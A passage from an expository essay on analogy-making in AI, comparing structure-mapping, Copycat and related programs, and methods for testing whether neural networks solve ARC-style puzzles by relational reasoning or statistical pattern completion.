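| Reason: length | explains[longer-than(bar3, bar5), takes-colour-of(bar3, bar5)] | explains[longer-than(bar7, bar2), takes-colour-of(bar7, bar2)] |
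| Reason: position | explains[left-of(bar3, bar5), takes-colour-of(bar3, bar5)] | explains[left-of(bar2, bar7), takes-colour-of(bar7, bar2)] |

Matching by position pairs bar3 with bar2, since each is on the left, and bar5 with bar7. This pairing satisfies one-to-one correspondence and parallel connectivity, and it counts as relational because it preserves "left of". But it preserves no other relation. The relation longer-than(bar3, bar5) would become longer-than(bar2, bar7), which is false, and the change of colour would go the wrong way.

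Matching by length pairs bar3 with bar7 and bar5 with bar2. It preserves "longer than", "takes colour of" and the higher-order relation that connects them. SME would reject the explanation based on position as self-contradictory, because its "left of" part would pair bar3 with bar2 while its "takes colour of" part would pair bar3 with bar7. Counting pairs of objects as well as relations, the length mapping contains five matches and the position mapping three. Systematicity favours the length mapping because that mapping keeps a connected explanation.

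Replacing the particular bars with x and y leaves what the demonstrations share:

explains[longer-than(x, y), takes-colour-of(x, y)].

In the test input, 4 4 0 6 6 6, the description includes longer-than(bar6, bar4). So x corresponds to bar6 and y to bar4, and the candidate inference is takes-colour-of(bar6, bar4). Since colour-of(bar4) = 4, the solver repaints the bar of 6s with 4s. If it assumes everything else stays the same, it gets 4 4 0 4 4 4.

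The solver finds the rule mainly by comparing the demonstrations with each other. If it compared only the first demonstration with the test, length and position would each match a single relation, and the structure would give no reason to prefer either. Choosing position would give the wrong answer, 6 6 0 6 6 6. If it compared only the second demonstration with the test, position would give the right answer, because the bar that changes is on the right in both.

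But structure-mapping doesn't guarantee the intended rule. Suppose the description also included "has at least three cells" as a reason for the change. Both bar3 and bar7 have this attribute, so the rival rule from the first section would survive the comparison too. We got only the intended rule because we left the rival out of the table. This is one form of the complaint from Hofstadter's group that hand-made descriptions already supply too much of the answer.

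### Raven's Progressive Matrices

The theory's strongest result on visual puzzles comes from a program that produces its own descriptions of drawings. *Modeling Visual Problem Solving as Analogical Reasoning* (Lovett and Forbus, 2017) presents a model that uses SME repeatedly to solve Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test. A typical problem shows a 3×3 array of images with the last one missing, and the test-taker chooses the missing image from eight options.

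The model receives drawings and automatically computes which shapes they contain and how the shapes are arranged. It can describe an image as groups of shapes, single shapes or the edges of shapes, and it starts at the highest level available. An earlier version by Lovett, Forbus and Usher, in *Analogy with Qualitative Spatial Representations Can Simulate Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, took its problems as PowerPoint drawings.

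It then compares neighbouring images in the top row and records how they differ. In one example, a shape moves from the left of another shape to its right while rotating clockwise. The model does the same for the middle row and uses SME to compare the two records. If the records don't align, it describes the images again in a different way, perhaps by splitting a shape into its edges. Once it has a pattern that fits both rows, it either works out what the missing image should contain or tries each option to see which makes the bottom row most like the top one.

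On the 60-problem Standard Progressive Matrices, Lovett and Forbus found that the model performed as well overall as the average American adult. *A Structure-Mapping Model of Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Lovett, Forbus and Usher, 2010) had reported that an earlier version performed better than most adults. Problems that were hard for the model were also hard for people. Lovett and Forbus then disabled some of the model's operations to see which problems it would fail. People had particular trouble with problems that required more abstract descriptions or complicated redescription.

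Northwestern University's *Making AI Systems See the World as Humans Do* (2017) presented such systems as new evidence that symbolic descriptions and analogy are important in visual reasoning. The match in difficulty supports that view, but a working program shows only that one method is sufficient. The program in *A Computational Model for Solving Problems from the Raven's Progressive Matrices* transforms and combines the images themselves, without relational descriptions. It solved between 33 and 38 of the same 60 problems, depending on its settings. A method that doesn't align relations can therefore solve more than half of the test.

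The result is also hard to extend to ARC. Lovett and Forbus developed their vocabulary of shapes and spatial relations for three kinds of visual problem, whereas every ARC task may need a relation that no earlier task used. Raven's also lets the model choose the closest answer. The model's description of a missing image might place one shape to the left of another without giving an exact location. An ARC solver has to fill in every cell, so it would also need a way to turn relations into a grid. The graph-based ARC solvers discussed later face this problem too.

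### Language models as writers of descriptions

SME can't process a story until someone has turned it into objects and relations, which a language model might be able to do. Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* with a system called YARN, whose task is to pick, from several stories, the one most analogous to a given story.

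YARN uses a language model to split each story into short phrases, one for each event, and then describe the events more abstractly. For example, "Johnny had too many projects" becomes "tasks workload". The model also labels this event a "struggle" and assigns it to a stage of the plot, and it can summarise all the events in a stage with one phrase. A separate program greedily matches the events of two stories, pairing each event with at most one other. YARN picks the story with the highest total score.

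This program is related to SME but doesn't require identical relations. It turns each phrase into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and scores two phrases by how closely their embeddings point in the same direction. Phrases that occur in similar contexts tend to score highly.

Khojasteh and colleagues tested two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on two sets of questions. One has 360 four-option questions about very short stories. The other, called ARN, has 1,096 two-option questions about longer stories. In ARN, the correct answer is either a "near" analogy, which resembles the original story on the surface, or a "far" one, which doesn't. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, using the best of the main settings for each column.

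| Method | Short stories | ARN, near | ARN, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Qwen alone | 41 | 79 | 52 |
| Qwen with mapping, no abstraction | 17 | 67 | 24 |
| Qwen with mapping and abstraction | 46 | 69 | 47 |
| Llama alone | 28 | 76 | 42 |
| Llama with mapping, no abstraction | 16 | 66 | 20 |
| Llama with mapping and abstraction | 45 | 73 | 46 |

Abstraction roughly doubled the mapping program's score on far analogies and improved its score on the short stories even more. This supports the view that a language model can supply useful descriptions. It is weaker evidence for structure-mapping as a way to find analogies, because the combined system still did worse than chance on far analogies. The short stories are also a doubtful test, because Khojasteh and colleagues found that the correct option often had the same grammatical form as the original, so a solver could choose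 it without comparing the events.

Some of the errors come from using embeddings. "Reward for hard work" and "rejection after hard work" share most of their words and can score as similar, although the outcomes are opposite. Gentner's requirement of identical relations would block that match, but it would also block many good matches where the language model used different words for the same relation.

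YARN beat chance on every category of ARN question only when the language model reduced each whole story to a single phrase, which left one item on each side and no structure to align. A larger language model would probably write better descriptions, but some ARN questions would still be a poor fit for this kind of mapping. In one, the two analogous stories illustrate the same moral through opposite events, with faithful children in one story and unfaithful children in the other.

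## Copycat: analogy that builds its own descriptions

SME compares descriptions that a person or another program has already written. Copycat, which Hofstadter began in 1983 and developed with Mitchell, receives only three short strings of letters. It works out how to describe them while it compares them, and it can abandon a description that doesn't help. It can also pair a concept with its opposite, the kind of match that the stories about faithful and unfaithful children required.

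In *The Copycat Project*, a chapter of *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, Hofstadter and Mitchell explain that the relation between a letter and the next one in the alphabet represents any relation other than sameness, such as "parent of" or "employed by". A run of consecutive letters like abc represents a family, a workplace or any other group linked by such a relation. They hoped that a very small subject would make it easier to see how concepts change to fit a situation.

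### Letter-string problems

If abc changes to abd, how should ijk change "in the same way"? Almost everyone says ijl, because they describe the change as replacing the rightmost letter by its successor, the next letter of the alphabet. But other rules also fit the only example. Replacing the rightmost letter with d gives ijd, replacing c with d leaves ijk unchanged because it has no c, and replacing every string with abd gives abd. Nothing in the problem makes ijl correct, but Hofstadter and Mitchell report that people seldom suggest the other answers and find them less compelling.

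The choice becomes harder when the new string is less like abc. For four other strings, the table shows some answers that Mitchell (2001) discusses in *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System*.

| New string | Answer from the literal rule | Other answers | What changes in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| iijjkk | iijjkl | iijjll | "letter" becomes "group of letters" |
| kji | kjj | lji | "rightmost" becomes "leftmost" |
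| | | kjh | "successor" becomes "predecessor" |
| mrrjjj | mrrjjk | mrrkkk | "letter" becomes "group of letters" |
| | | mrrjjjj | the group's length changes, not its letter |
| xyz | none, as z has no successor | xyd | the rightmost letter becomes d |
| | | wyz | "rightmost" becomes "leftmost" and "successor" becomes "predecessor" |

Most people settle for mrrkkk in the third problem. That answer ignores the most noticeable thing about abc, its alphabetical order, which the letters m, r and j don't share. But the lengths of the groups m, rr and jjj do go up in order, as 1, 2, 3. Replacing the last length with its successor gives 1, 2, 4 and the answer mrrjjjj, which many people prefer once they have seen it.

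Hofstadter uses the word "slippage" for each of these replacements of one concept with a related one, and he thinks slippages need a reason. Suppose aabc changes to aabd, and we want to change ijkk in the same way. Applying the rule literally gives ijkl, and treating kk as a unit gives ijll. Some people also notice that the doubled letters are at opposite ends. If aa corresponds to kk, then c corresponds to i, and we have to read the second string backwards. "Successor" then becomes "predecessor", and the answer is hjkk. The same slippages would turn ijk into hjk in the first problem, but that answer seems bizarre because nothing about ijk suggests reading it backwards.

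Copycat is given the order of the letters in both directions, and that a is first and z is last. It has no information about their shapes or sounds or the words they spell. It can count, though it is biased against using numbers above about three. In its alphabet no letter follows z, so it can't produce xya for xyz, the answer most people give. Mitchell and Hofstadter ruled this answer out deliberately to see how the program would respond when its first attempt failed.

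### The parts of the program

Copycat's long-term memory is the *Slipnet*, a network of about 60 concepts, including the letters, some small numbers, "leftmost", "successor", "group" and "opposite". Each concept has an activation, a number representing how relevant it currently seems. Activation rises when the program finds an instance of the concept, spreads to neighbouring concepts, and decays if nothing renews it. Each concept also has a fixed *conceptual depth*, which is greater for concepts further from direct observation. "Opposite" is deeper than "successor", which is deeper than the letter a. The program gives deeper concepts more influence once it has found them.

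The links between nodes determine which slippages can happen. A shorter link makes a slippage easier, and a link's length can change during a run. Some links are labelled by another node. For example, "opposite" labels both the link between "successor" and "predecessor" and the link between "first" and "last". As "opposite" becomes more active, both links get shorter, so conditions that make one of these slippages more likely also make the other more likely.

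The *Workspace* is the short-term memory. At the start it contains the three strings, with a note of which letters are adjacent and which are at the ends. The program then adds structures to them. It can describe a letter as "last in the alphabet", link two letters as successor and predecessor, combine letters into a group, pair an object in one string with an object in another, or propose a rule for the change from abc to abd.

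Small pieces of code called *codelets* do this work, usually in three stages. Huang (2018), in *Reimplementation and Reinterpretation of the Copycat Project*, describes how a "scout" codelet picks some objects and checks for any reason to build a particular structure on them. If there is one, a "strength-tester" assesses how well the structure would fit. If the structure is strong enough, a "builder" tries to add it, which may mean competing with an existing structure.

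The *Coderack* holds the codelets waiting to run. The program picks the next codelet at random, with better odds for more urgent ones, and no part of it plans the whole run. A codelet's urgency depends on how promising its structure looked at the previous stage, so the program develops strong candidates quickly but occasionally returns to weak ones. Active concepts in the Slipnet also add codelets that search for more examples of those concepts.

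*Temperature* measures how disorganised the Workspace is. It starts at 100, falls as the program builds strong structures that fit together, and rises when structures break. It also controls how random the program's choices are. Suppose two incompatible structures have strengths s₁ and s₂. In a simplified version of the contest between them, the first wins with probability

s₁ᵏ / (s₁ᵏ + s₂ᵏ),

where k increases as the temperature falls. If the strengths are 60 and 40, the stronger structure wins 60% of the time when k = 1 and 88% of the time when k = 5. Early in a run, when the strengths rest on little information, the program often tries the weaker option. Later it seldom does.

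Mitchell justifies the randomness with the example of a car that won't start. It makes sense to check whether the timing belt is broken before wondering whether a neighbour has cut it, but you should be able to consider sabotage if all the likely explanations fail or you hear complaints about the neighbour. Similarly, a program has to keep unlikely ideas available to find mrrjjjj, but it would never finish if it gave all ideas equal attention.

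Copycat is a program for relational matching, since it aligns the parts of two strings by their relations. It is "statistical" only in the sense that its behaviour results from thousands of weighted random choices. Its answers aren't statistical pattern completion, because it has no earlier data to learn from and begins every problem in the same state.

### A run that ends in wyz

Mitchell and Hofstadter's *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts* (1989) follows one run of Copycat on the problem "abc changes to abd, so what does xyz change to?"

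The program first finds the obvious view of the strings. Codelets link the neighbouring letters within each string and pair c with z, because both are rightmost, and the temperature falls from 100 to 76. One codelet has proposed that y is the predecessor of z, but "successor" is already active, so the program replaces this proposal with a link from y to its successor, z. The program then groups abc and xyz as rising sequences, pairs a with x and b with y, and adopts the rule "replace the rightmost letter by its successor". All these structures fit together, and the temperature is nearly zero.

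Then the program tries to apply the rule and fails, because z has no successor. This sends the temperature back to 100, so existing structures break more easily and weak competing structures can replace them. The pairing of a with x breaks. Since z caused the failure, its node in the Slipnet becomes highly active, and activation spreads to "last in the alphabet" and then to "first in the alphabet".

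After several unsuccessful attempts at a new view, a codelet proposes pairing a with z. This requires two slippages, from "leftmost" to "rightmost" and from "first" to "last". The program had not treated "first" or "last" as relevant before the failure. Even after it, on most runs the program never makes this pairing or soon destroys it.

In this run it survives and changes how the program describes xyz. If a corresponds to z, then the sequence that starts at a and goes up corresponds to one that starts at z and goes down. Codelets reverse the links between x, y and z, the temperature drops to 60, and it keeps falling as c pairs with x. The program now has the slippages it needs to translate the rule:

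- "rightmost" becomes "leftmost"
- "successor" becomes "predecessor"

The new rule is "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", which turns xyz into wyz.

SME could not match "successor" with "predecessor" directly, because it requires relations to be identical. It could find the same mapping if someone described both strings in terms of steps from an end of the alphabet, since b is one step from a and y is one step from z. But whoever wrote that description would already have had the insight. Copycat reaches that insight by failing and trying again, although its designers supplied the link between the two concepts.

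### How often each answer occurs

Copycat's answers vary between runs. In Mitchell's 1,000 runs on mrrjjj, it answered mrrkkk 705 times, with a mean final temperature of 43, and mrrjjjj only 42 times, but with a mean final temperature of 21. Mitchell takes frequency as a measure of how obvious an answer is to the program, and final temperature as a measure of the answer's quality by the program's own criteria, with lower temperatures indicating better answers. On this reading, Copycat resembles people, who mostly say mrrkkk but often find mrrjjjj more satisfying.

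The long answer is rare because it requires several unlikely steps. In a run that Mitchell describes in detail, the program detected early on that rr has a length of 2, but it did not build on this and "length" faded. Later, with rr and jjj already grouped, it treated the single m as a group of one. That made length relevant again, codelets linked 1 to 2 and 2 to 3, and the program described the whole string as a rising sequence like abc. The final temperature was 11. People don't normally describe one letter as a group, and the program did so only because the rest of the string and the comparison with abc made it useful.

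Mitchell and Hofstadter give no counts for xyz in the 1989 paper, but they say that the answer wyz is rare and that xyd, yyz, and an unchanged xyz are all more common. The answer yyz is partly like wyz, since it changes the leftmost letter, but it replaces that letter with its successor instead of its predecessor.

These results show that the design can find subtle answers without always preferring them, which is what Hofstadter wanted. They are weaker evidence about how people think. The designers defined the temperature score, so a low temperature for mrrjjjj partly reflects their view of what makes an analogy good. Hofstadter believed that casual discussions with a few friends were enough to check whether the program's answers seemed natural. In *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) object that this makes it hard to find out when one is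 wrong. They also report that Mitchell's experiment comparing Copycat with people had mixed results.

### The dispute over ready-made descriptions

Copycat was part of a wider argument about how to study analogy. In *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy*, Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) criticised programs such as SME for starting from hand-written descriptions. They argued that the most useful way to describe a situation depends on what you are comparing it with, so no separate module can prepare the right description before the comparison begins. They also argued that whoever gives a program a short description containing what matters has already done the hardest part of the work. They concluded that perception can't be separated from the rest of thought "even in principle", and that hand-written descriptions would "prove to be a dead end".

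Mitchell later illustrated the difficulty with the word "bridge". Joe Biden once called himself a bridge to a future generation of leaders. For a program to find the likeness to the Golden Gate Bridge, someone has to describe that bridge first. They could treat "bridge" as a property of the Golden Gate, an object with properties of its own, or a relation connecting the structure, San Francisco and Marin County. If the description of Biden's remark makes "bridge" a relation between only two things, Biden and the future generation, SME can't pair it with a relation among three. A person who knows the intended comparison will choose matching forms without noticing the choice.

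In their reply, Forbus and colleagues accept that comparison can change a description. They cite an experiment in which people compared a drawing of a creature with an ambiguous hand to other creatures. People said both creatures had three prongs when the other one had three, and four when it had four. But this doesn't mean that a single process has to both describe and compare. A program could make a rough description, compare, use the result to improve the description, and compare again. Biologists learn a great deal by studying lungs and circulation separately, even though the two depend on each other.

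Forbus and colleagues could point to a program that worked this way, PHINEAS, which Brian Falkenhainer built in the 1980s. It used SME to explain physical events. In one case, PHINEAS was given a description of a hot brick cooling in water but had no theory of heat. It searched its memory for something that behaved similarly and found a case of liquid flow. SME then drew much the same analogy as in the beaker and coffee example. PHINEAS used its stored knowledge of physics to fill in missing details, such as what the flow passes through, sometimes by making further comparisons. Finally, it tested whether the new theory accounted for the cooling.

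Forbus and colleagues also applied the complaint about hand-made descriptions to Copycat, whose designers chose every concept, permitted slippage and conceptual depth. They counted 24 types of codelet, 41 slippages and 26 predicates, the terms the program uses to describe letters and their relations. PHINEAS, by comparison, had 174 predicates. Copycat also doesn't perceive anything in the usual sense, since its input already consists of separate, identified letters. They argued that setting the links by hand to get appealing results is just the sort of tailoring that Chalmers and colleagues condemned.

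One of their examples matches letters with planets. If abc becomes abd, then "Mercury, Venus, Earth" should become "Mercury, Venus, Mars" rather than "Mercury, Venus, Jupiter", because Mars is the next planet out from the Sun after Earth. SME could find this answer by pairing alphabetical order with closeness to the Sun, even if nobody had ever connected the two. Copycat would need a link between those concepts in the Slipnet beforehand.

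The example is a fair criticism of Copycat, but SME succeeds on it only if both descriptions use a common relation, such as "greater than", applied to position in the alphabet in one case and closeness to the Sun in the other. Forbus and colleagues admit that SME would fail to match "Fred is louder than Gina" with "Bruno is bigger than Peewee" if the descriptions used "louder" and "bigger" as unrelated terms. So people have to specify in advance which concepts may replace each other in Copycat, and they have to give SME descriptions whose terms already agree.

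Chalmers and colleagues were right that a program's success on descriptions written for the purpose doesn't show that it could solve the problem from scratch. Forbus and colleagues' reply refutes their stronger claim, that describing and comparing are inseparable in principle. PHINEAS combined separate modules for the two tasks, as did Lovett and Forbus's later model of Raven's matrices. Forbus and colleagues also showed that Copycat had avoided hand-written descriptions only by relying on hand-written concepts, but they did not show that any program could acquire the concepts it needs.

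### Grids without objects

This dispute matters in practice for ARC, because its grids contain only cells, with no objects marked. The structure-mapping solution to the bar puzzle began with names such as bar3 and bar5, so somebody had already decided to treat 3 3 3 as one object.

That decision can depend on the rule. Consider the row 0 1 1 2 0 0. If the output is 0 0 0 1 1 2, it makes sense to treat 1 1 2 as a single object that moved to the right edge. If the output is 1 1 0 0 0 2, it makes more sense to see two objects, with 1 1 moving to the left edge and 2 to the right. The input is the same in both cases, so a program that looks only at the input can't determine which description it will need.

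The solver can't prepare every description in advance either. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to divide a row of n cells into consecutive segments, because each of the n − 1 boundaries between cells can either be a cut or not. This gives 32 ways for six cells and more than 500 million for 30. Two-dimensional grids allow far more, and the solver must still choose which properties and relations to record.

These facts support the weaker version of Chalmers and colleagues' argument. A solver has to use the demonstrations to guide how it describes the grids, and we should be cautious about a high score from a program that is given the objects ready-made. But the modular approach remains possible. A program could first treat touching cells of the same colour as an object, look for a rule, and switch to touching cells of any colour if it finds none. Chollet's restriction to core knowledge helps because it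 limits the kinds of description worth trying.

Copycat itself could not solve even the bar puzzle. If we wrote the cells as letters, it could group the letters in a bar and notice the bar's length. But it assumes that exactly one letter changes between the first string and the second, whereas the first demonstration changes three cells. It also has no concept of "longer than". Someone would have to add the concept, the codelets that look for it and a new form of rule, and then make similar additions for the next puzzle.

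### Metacat and Phaeaco

Hofstadter's students tried to overcome some of these limits. Marshall (1999) observed that Copycat keeps no record of what it has done, so it can't tell that it keeps making the same mistake or explain why one answer is better than another. Marshall's program, Metacat, records the main events of each run. When the record shows that the program is repeating itself, special codelets discourage the ideas that led to the repetition. Metacat also stores its answers and the main ideas behind them in a lasting memory, so it can compare xyd with wyz and comment on the difference in simple English. Given an answer, it can work backwards to find a justification.

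Metacat can also handle changes to more than one letter. In one of Marshall's problems, eqe changes to qeq, and the program must change abbbc in the same way. The group lengths in abbbc are 1, 3, 1, so swapping them gives 3, 1, 3 and the answer aaabccc. This change is much richer than replacing a single letter, though it is still limited to letter strings. Marshall also describes cases in which the program produced implausible rules or characterised its own answers badly. He continued to maintain Metacat, and his *Metacat Home Page* (2016) offers an updated version for download.

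Phaeaco, a program Harry Foundalis described in his 2006 dissertation, applied related ideas to pictures. It attempted Bongard problems, named after the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard, who published 100 of them in the 1960s. Each problem shows six pictures on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to say what distinguishes the two sets. In one of the easiest, the shapes on the left are large and those on the right are small. Others depend on relations between shapes, or on features that a solver would hardly notice in a single picture.

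Phaeaco started from the pictures' pixels and had to find the lines and shapes itself. This answered the objection that Copycat's input had already been divided into objects, but Phaeaco solved only a small part of Bongard's collection. Bongard problems also require less than ARC in one respect, because the solver only has to state the distinction, not draw anything.

### Why the design did not grow

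In 2001 Mitchell wrote that no one had yet shown whether such a system would work with a much larger set of concepts, such as those needed for images, but that she believed it would. By 2021 she had listed several obstacles. People had built the network of concepts by hand, so Copycat showed how to adapt existing concepts but not how to learn new ones. It received both situations to compare, so it never had to recall a relevant one from memory. Its architecture and settings were also complicated and "somewhat ad hoc".

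The first of these is probably the most important, because the work increases with each new concept. A designer has to decide how deep the concept is, which others it can slip into and how easily, and which codelets will detect it. Each addition can also alter the balance among the existing concepts. Huang, who rewrote Copycat in another programming language, concluded that generalising the hand-made parts to other subjects would take a lot of time. He suggested that a program might learn the Slipnet from experience, but had no such solution for the Workspace, whose structures are specific to letters.

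Huang also blames the lack of progress on the difficulty of the software. A program that makes random choices can give the wrong frequencies without any sign of which part is at fault, and researchers may have to spend a long time understanding it before they can extend it. Marshall rewrote Copycat in a different language before building Metacat. But the difficulty of the software seems a less convincing explanation, since Marshall thanked Mitchell for writing the original so clearly that he could understand how it worked.

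Another explanation is that growth wasn't the main aim. Hofstadter and Mitchell wanted to understand how concepts adapt, and they thought they could see this better in a tiny subject than in a realistic one. Hofstadter's group therefore tended to build a new program for each small world, such as Tabletop for objects on a café table and Letter Spirit for designing typefaces. Each gave some evidence that the approach was not specific to letters. But none could use the concepts of the others, so they did not combine into one program with a wider range.

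Sotoudeh and Thakur (2020), in *Analogy-Making as a Core Primitive in the Software Engineering Toolbox*, adapted parts of Copycat's design in a simpler form for Sifter, a program that compares pieces of software. In one example, it matches functions in two command-line programs, bash and fish, so that a programmer who knows bash can find the corresponding part of fish. Sifter treats analogy as a search for a sequence of rules to apply, and it accepts descriptions that use any relations. This makes it easier to move to a new subject, but someone still has to supply a description of the software.

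The Santa Fe Institute's *AI Models of Conceptual Abstraction and Analogy-Making* (2023) proposes applying ideas from Copycat and Metacat to letter strings, Bongard problems and ARC. It also proposes developing Situate, a program that combines a Copycat-style architecture with deep learning to recognise situations in images. A neural network could then learn to recognise objects that Copycat's designers would have had to define by hand.

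## Statistical pattern completion and how to test for it

Unlike Copycat, a neural network has learned from earlier data, and we can't tell from a correct answer alone how much the answer depended on that data. To find out, we need to define statistical pattern completion so that some result could count as evidence that the network isn't doing it.

### What the hypothesis claims

Taken literally, "producing the continuation that regularities in earlier data make most likely" describes everything a language model does. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, write a model's answer as, in simplified form,

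h(f, w, x) = arg max P(y | f, w, x),

where f is the kind of task, x is the particular problem, and w is the set of conditions it assumes, such as the order of the alphabet. The formula picks the answer y to which the model gives the highest probability. A network that had learned to match relations perfectly would also fit it, because its weights would make the correct grid the most probable one.

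The hypothesis becomes testable if we narrow two of its terms. "Earlier data" should mean everything that shaped the weights before the model received the puzzle, including practice puzzles but excluding the puzzle's own demonstrations. A "regularity" should involve surface features of the data, such as particular symbols, lengths, positions or formats. In an example from Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, ChatGPT answered for a few months after its release that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers. The trick question with one kilo of each is common on the web, and the model gave the answer that usually follows those words.

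We can describe a puzzle by its relations and its surface. If a solver matches relations, its accuracy should stay the same when the surface is replaced with another that is equally easy to read. If it completes patterns, its accuracy should fall as the surface becomes less like the training data, even though the relations stay the same. A system that does some of each will get worse on unfamiliar surfaces without failing completely.

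### The argument that networks can do nothing else

Chollet argues in his textbook that a neural network is a curve fitted to its training data and gives sensible answers only near that data. ARC's rules are supposed to be far from anything in that data. If both claims are right, a network can solve only the ARC puzzles that happen to resemble its training data.

The claim about curve fitting is true, but it describes how a network gets its weights, not what they compute. For example, a general procedure for addition would fit a set of sums as well as any shortcut. Chollet replies that training seldom finds such procedures. A network that has seen hundreds of thousands of sums still gets some wrong, and one that has learned to sort five numbers needs retraining before it can sort ten. He concedes that a continuous curve can imitate a step-by-step program to some extent, so the disagreement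 is about what training tends to produce, which experiments can test.

*Deep Learning with Python* also compares a trained network to a static database, which can retrieve what it holds but can't adapt. This seems fair for a single pass through the network, but it fits test-time training less well, because that method adjusts the weights using the current puzzle's demonstrations. A reasoning model's weights stay fixed, but each step it writes becomes input for the next. Chollet accepts that such methods made a difference. He writes that OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, showed "signs of genuine fluid intelligence", though he thought it used far too much computing power on each task.

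Whether a puzzle is "near" the data depends on how we measure distance. Cell by cell, the bar puzzle's first demonstration, 3 3 3 0 5, has almost nothing in common with its test input, 4 4 0 6 6 6. But if we describe each row by the lengths of its longer and shorter bars, the two demonstrations become (3, 1) and (4, 1) and the test input becomes (3, 2), which are all close together. If training leads a network's layers to compute something like these lengths, the network can handle rows that look quite new, because their lengths are still close to those in the data.

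This also makes the claim hard to refute. We can explain any failure by saying that the puzzle was far from the network's training data, and any success by saying that it was near. To avoid circular reasoning, we have to decide what counts as near before we see the result.

People wrote each ARC rule by hand, but an unfamiliar rule may still be made of familiar parts. Chollet proposes a "kaleidoscope hypothesis", on which everything we meet is a recombination of a fairly small number of "atoms of meaning". If ARC rules drew on 50 basic operations, there would be 125,000 sequences of three operations, which a developer could cover with generated practice puzzles, but more than 300 million sequences of five. A network could still solve the longer ones if it could combine operations it had learned separately, which Chollet's textbook says language models can't do. So the claim that ARC lies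 far from the training data partly assumes what the argument was meant to show.

### Chollet's two kinds of analogy

*Deep Learning with Python* bases its view of deep learning on a distinction between two kinds of analogy. *Value-centric* analogy judges how similar things are overall. For example, someone who finds many beetles in a garden can sort them into rough types, then guess whether a new beetle bites by seeing which type it most resembles. *Program-centric* analogy looks for structure that things share exactly. A programmer who notices that two pieces of code do the same job on different data can use it to write one general function that replaces both.

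| | Value-centric | Program-centric |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | By distance, as more or less alike | By exact match of structure |
| Result | A prototype, roughly an average of the cases | The structure that the cases share |
| Experience needed | A great deal | As few as two cases |
| What it supports | Perception and intuition | Reasoning and planning |

Program-centric analogy is close to Gentner's structure-mapping, which also requires relations to match exactly. Value-centric analogy covers the categorising that Hofstadter's broad thesis includes, such as tasting a dish and thinking "okra curry". Copycat is hard to place because it builds definite structures but treats some slippages as easier than others. Chollet thinks almost all thought mixes the two kinds. He also thinks deep learning is very good at value-centric analogy but has "basically no ability" to produce program-centric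 analogy.

Even with this distinction, we can't tell which kind of analogy a particular network has made. If its internal numbers encode relations, comparing them by distance can give the same answer as comparing structures, as it did when (3, 2) turned out to be close to (3, 1). Unless we look inside the network, we have to judge from how its answers change when we change the puzzle.

### A shortcut in the bar puzzle

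In both demonstrations of the bar puzzle, the shorter bar is a single cell. A solver could therefore adopt the rule "copy the colour of the single isolated cell". This gives 5 5 5 0 5 for the first demonstration and 2 0 2 2 2 2 for the second, both correct. The test input, 4 4 0 6 6 6, has no isolated cell, so the rule gives no answer.

A network might well learn such a rule if many of its training puzzles used a lone cell to show which colour to paint with. The shortcut would work as well as the intended rule on those puzzles, so training on them would not favour either one. Testing which rule the network learned requires puzzles where the two rules give different answers.

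For example, if each row has two bars of different lengths, each one to five cells long, there are ten possible pairs of lengths. The table gives the results for three rules that all fit the demonstrations.

| Rule | Pairs correct | Pairs of lengths it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The longer bar takes the colour of the shorter | 10 of 10 | None |
| Any bar of three or more cells takes the colour of the other | 6 of 10 | 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 3 and 5, 4 and 5 |
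| Copy the colour of the isolated cell | 4 of 10 | Every pair without a single cell |

The list of errors shows that the solver never compares the bars with each other. From a score of 60% alone, a reader might conclude that it half understands "longer than".

Whole research fields take shortcuts too, according to Chollet's textbook. Its "shortcut rule" is that people who optimise one measure tend to succeed on that measure but do worse on everything it leaves out. For example, Netflix offered a million-dollar prize for better film recommendations but never used the winning system because it was too complex to run.

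### Changing the surface but keeping the rule

The bar puzzle also shows which features can vary without changing the intended rule, and how a solver might fail for reasons that have little to do with relations.

The simplest change is to rename the symbols. If every 4 becomes a 9 and every 6 becomes a 1, the test input is 9 9 0 1 1 1 and the answer is 9 9 0 9 9 9. This is a clean test for ARC because its colours have no order. Because letters have an order, a solver given a scrambled alphabet must look up which letter follows which and remember it while working out the rule, so a failure might come from limited working memory.

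We can also change how the puzzle looks, for instance by standing the bars upright or scattering a few stray cells around them. The relation "longer than" stays the same, but a solver may have trouble finding the bars. A text format can make this harder, because if the model reads a grid 30 cells wide row by row, two cells that touch vertically are 30 digits apart.

New instances of the same rule help expose shortcuts, as the table of bar lengths showed. But if the new bars are 14 and 15 cells long, a solver that understands "longer" may still miscount.

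The last change is to the medium, for example showing the grids as pictures or telling the puzzle as a story about two queues of people. A solver may fail on the picture because it misread the image, or on the story because it did not realise that the queues stand for anything.

The opposite test keeps the surface the same and changes the rule. If the demonstrations showed the shorter bar taking the colour of the longer one, the same test input would become 6 6 0 6 6 6. A solver that still answered 4 4 0 4 4 4 would be making the same mistake ChatGPT made about the feathers.

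Wu and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general method. They took 11 kinds of task on which language models did well and changed an assumption that usually goes unsaid. One was arithmetic in base 9, where the largest digit is 8, so that 35 + 48 makes 84 instead of 83. They call these "counterfactual" tasks. To make sure that a model had taken in the new assumption, they added a much easier comprehension check, which in this case asked for the next number after a given one. (In base 9, 10 comes straight after 8.)

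The four models that Wu and colleagues tested, including GPT-4, mostly did better than chance on the changed tasks but consistently worse than on the ordinary ones. They concluded that the models relied at least partly on procedures tied to the usual conditions. As they point out, this follows only if the changed task is no harder in itself. That assumption is usually the weakest part of such arguments, and it became the main issue in the dispute over letter strings.

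A good result on a changed puzzle isn't conclusive either, since the developer may have trained the model on similarly changed puzzles.

### GPT-3 on letter strings

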